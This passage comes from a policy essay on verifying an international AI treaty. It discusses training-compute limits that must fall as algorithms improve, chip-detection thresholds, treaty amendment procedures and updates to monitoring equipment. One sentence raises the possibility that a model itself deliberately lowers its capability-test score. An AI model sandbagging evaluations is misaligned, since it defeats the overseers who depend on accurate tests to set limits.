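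The organisers can limit the damage by agreeing in advance on an end date, a pass mark and a modest next step if the equipment passes, such as installing it in one volunteer data centre in each country. Governments also shouldn't delay other measures until the trial ends. They can exchange incident reports and count chips in known data centres without new equipment. A trial without legal consequences is itself a confidence-building measure, so it doesn't need a treaty.

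### A training limit that has to keep falling

Even a method that passes every trial can become inadequate because the technology it monitors changes. A limit on training compute is the clearest case. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that improvements in algorithms make AI training about six times more efficient each year. A developer can then reach the same capability with a sixth of the operations. To hold capability steady, a limit that starts at 10²⁵ operations has to fall after *t* years to

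*L*(*t*) = 10²⁵ / 6^*t*

If the computation needed to train a given model falls 36-fold in two years, the parties would have to lower a limit of 10²⁵ operations to about 2.8 × 10²³ to keep restricting the same models. If they leave the limit at 10²⁵, a developer could by then lawfully train a model that would have taken 3.6 × 10²⁶ operations when the parties signed the agreement.

A lower limit is also harder to verify, because fewer chips are enough to exceed it. Suppose a cheater has 90 days for a hidden training run and each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

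| Time since signing | Limit that holds capability steady | Chips needed to reach it in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | About 3,200 |
| 1 year | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | About 540 |
| 2 years | 2.8 × 10²³ | About 90 |
| 3 years | 4.6 × 10²² | About 15 |

At the start, the verifier has to find a hidden data centre with 3,200 chips. Three years later it has to find two servers with 15 chips between them, and faster chips would reduce the number further. The revision therefore has to change the detection methods as well as the figure in the treaty, because methods that can find 3,200 chips, such as watching for unusual electricity use, cannot find 15.

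In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) respond to this by proposing limits on research as well as compute. Their draft treaty, written at MIRI, would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The treaty would also ban research that makes the agreement harder to verify or that advances AI towards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at all cognitive tasks.

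Without the ban on research, algorithmic progress at the sixfold rate would close the gap between the two thresholds in about two and a half years. By then a training run that once needed 10²⁴ operations would need only 10²², and nobody would be monitoring it. The ban should slow this progress, but verifying it relies mainly on interviews and whistleblowers, because an idea for a better algorithm is much easier to hide than a data centre.

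The parties also can't rely on a fixed formula in the treaty, because nobody knows how fast efficiency will grow. Somebody has to measure progress and correct the limit. The right limit after two years would be about 1.1 × 10²⁴ if efficiency grew threefold a year, but 10²³, about eleven times lower, if it grew tenfold. An agreement that restricted large experiments might itself slow that growth.

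Outsiders have difficulty estimating how much compute was used to train an AI model. Scher and colleagues compared notable models by training compute, but had confident estimates for only some because public data was lacking. A verifier that relied on such estimates could misjudge the models it most needs to understand.

A verifier with access to the data centres, though, can count compute much more easily than it can measure capability, and can stop a forbidden training run before the model exists. A capability test can be run only after a model has been trained, and the developer or even the model itself may deliberately lower the score. It makes sense to enforce a limit on compute and use capability tests to decide where to set it. If models trained with 10²⁴ operations begin to pass tests that once required 10²⁵, the limit should be lowered.

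### How other treaties change their own rules

Treaties usually change by amendment, which each government has to ratify. That is far too slow for a limit that may be six times too high after a year. Some treaties have quicker procedures for technical matters.

The Chemical Weapons Convention separates amendments from "changes" to its annexes, which contain the lists of chemicals and the inspection procedures. Any member can propose a change if it concerns only administrative or technical matters. Under Article XV, the head of the OPCW has 60 days to evaluate the proposal, and the Executive Council has 90 days to make a recommendation. If the Council recommends the change and no member objects within another 90 days, the change passes. It binds every member 180 days later without ratification by any parliament. If a member objects, the annual conference decides, by a two-thirds majority if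 it can't reach consensus.

An uncontested change takes about 14 months if every deadline is used in full. One contested change took about 20 months from the first proposal to taking effect. In October 2018, after the nerve agent attack in Salisbury that March, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding the family of chemicals involved to the convention's strictest list, and Russia made its own proposal. The conference adopted both in November 2019, and the additions took effect in June 2020. This delay was tolerable for chemicals because the convention already banned any use of a poison as a weapon. It could matter more for an AI agreement, because the compute needed for a given AI capability would fall about twentyfold in 20 months at a sixfold annual rate.

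The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, lets its members adjust how fast they phase out the chemicals it already covers. A member has to circulate its proposal at least six months before the annual meeting. If the members try and fail to reach consensus, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The adjustment normally binds all members, including those that voted against it, six months after the official notice.

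The members soon used this power to make major changes. The original protocol required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs, the main ozone-destroying chemicals, by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the members changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Panels of scientists and engineers review the evidence at least every four years, which gives the members regular information about whether the rules still suit the problem.

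But an adjustment can't add a new group of chemicals. When the members wanted to control HFCs, which replaced CFCs and turned out to warm the climate, they had to negotiate an amendment. They adopted it in 2016, it took effect in 2019, and it binds only the countries that ratify it.

Scher and colleagues want very few parties to have the power to change their agreement. They argue that an agreement responds fastest when few parties have to consent to a change. An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members, and a technical body would coordinate restrictions and verification. The thresholds could change after the agreement took effect.

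| | Who decides | Vote | Time from proposal to effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical convention, change to an annex | The Executive Council recommends, and any member can object | No objection, or two-thirds of the conference | About 14 months if uncontested and all deadlines are used |
| Montreal Protocol, adjustment | The annual meeting of members | Consensus, or two-thirds with majorities of both groups of countries | About a year at the quickest |
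| Draft AI treaty of Scher and colleagues | An Executive Council, at first the United States and China | Presumably both, while there are only two | Potentially as soon as both agree |

None of these procedures guarantees a fast decision. In a council of two, either member can block a change indefinitely. The missile treaties gave their commissions similar freedom to revise procedures, but this worked only while both governments wanted the treaties to succeed. Under the two older treaties, members can overrule a single objector, but doing so takes a year or more. The United States and China are unlikely to accept a vote that lets other countries impose a limit on them. The Montreal rule requiring separate majorities comes closest to a compromise, because it prevents one group of countries from outvoting the other.

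### The fear of being bound by later changes

Governments have good reasons to dislike flexible rules. The drafters of the Chemical Weapons Convention let members change most of the inspection annex quickly, but only a full amendment can alter the part on challenge inspections. They evidently didn't want the quicker procedure to be used to expand the most intrusive power in the treaty. As a result, the rules for challenge inspections, which no member has ever requested, are among the hardest parts of the treaty to repair.

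The United States also faces a constitutional problem. The Senate consents to a treaty as it stands, and critics ask how an international body can then change what Americans have to do. In 2006 a federal appeals court ruled that decisions by the Montreal Protocol's members about exemptions for a pesticide were not law that American courts could enforce, partly because treating them as law would raise doubts about handing legislative power to an international body. Congress can avoid much of this difficulty by legislating in advance. The Clean Air Act, for example, requires the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up a phase-out if the protocol's schedule becomes stricter. An American law on AI could similarly authorise officials to apply lower limits, within a range that Congress had approved.

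With AI, the timing of a revision can also favor one country. Suppose one country has just finished a training run of 9 × 10²⁴ operations, and its rival is halfway through a similar one. The first country now has a strong incentive to propose cutting the limit to 2 × 10²⁴ on safety grounds, which would preserve its lead. The rival will see this and refuse, even if the cut is necessary. Letting unfinished runs continue would remove that objection, but developers would then start long runs just before every review.

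A fixed timetable of default cuts would avoid most of these problems. The treaty could cut the limit by a factor of 2.4 every six months, or roughly sixfold a year, unless the council votes otherwise. Neither country would choose when a cut happens, and developers would know years in advance what to expect. A government that blocked a council decision would let the cut go ahead, whereas it would keep the old limit if every change needed unanimous consent. Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention follow the same "red light" procedure, in which an inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council votes to stop it.

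To be acceptable, the timetable needs bounds on how far the council can change it. The treaty might let the council stop the cuts or double their speed if capability tests justify it, but require a full amendment to lower the limit below a floor such as 10²² operations. From a starting limit of 10²⁵, the scheduled cuts would reach that floor in just under four years. The parties would have to negotiate again by then anyway, because they would need entirely different methods to verify a limit that low, as the table of chips shows.

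Governments can still leave if they dislike the result, as most arms control treaties allow. A strict automatic schedule might make withdrawal more likely, and a treaty protects little once a major power leaves. But a limit that stays fixed could also cause the treaty to collapse, because the cautious party has little reason to keep accepting inspections once the limit clearly no longer restrains anything.

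### Changing the equipment

Repairs to the monitoring equipment can't wait for a council, because a cheat could exploit a flaw in a network tap's software the same night someone discovers it. But a quick repair is also a good opportunity for sabotage, since whoever writes the new software could add a backdoor to every data centre under the agreement at once. Bucknall and colleagues' warning about jointly built infrastructure applies to each update as much as to the original device.

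Both countries' engineers could examine a proposed update on the permanent servers at the trial site and test it against every violation staged so far, including every successful attack. If the tests were automated, this might take a day or two. Until the tests were finished, the countries could fall back on a cruder method, such as cutting the affected servers' outside connections or sending inspectors to watch them, just as American inspectors at Votkinsk could open a canister while the X-ray scanner was in dispute.

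An agreement could sort its changes by how much each one asks of the prover:

| Change | Who could approve it | Target time |
|---|---|---|
| Software repair that collects no new data | Engineers from both sides, after tests at the trial site | Days |
| Larger samples or a different alarm threshold | The technical body, unless a party objects | Weeks |
| Scheduled cut in the training limit | Automatic, unless the council votes otherwise | Every six months |
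| New kinds of data, or access to new kinds of places | The governments, with ratification if their law requires it | Months to years |

Governments will argue about which of these rows some changes belong in. For instance, a larger sample lets the verifier's computers read more of the prover's data, so a government could claim that the increase counts as new access. The treaty can reduce such disputes by setting numerical limits, such as allowing the technical body to raise the sample to at most 10,000 answers a day.

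Revisions of the kind in the last row will always be slow, and the IAEA's experience after 1991 suggests that they can take many years. Negotiators should therefore ask for broad access at the start, when both governments want the agreement, and let inspectors use only part of it at first. Expanding an inspection within limits that a parliament has already approved is much easier than going back to that parliament for approval after a violation.
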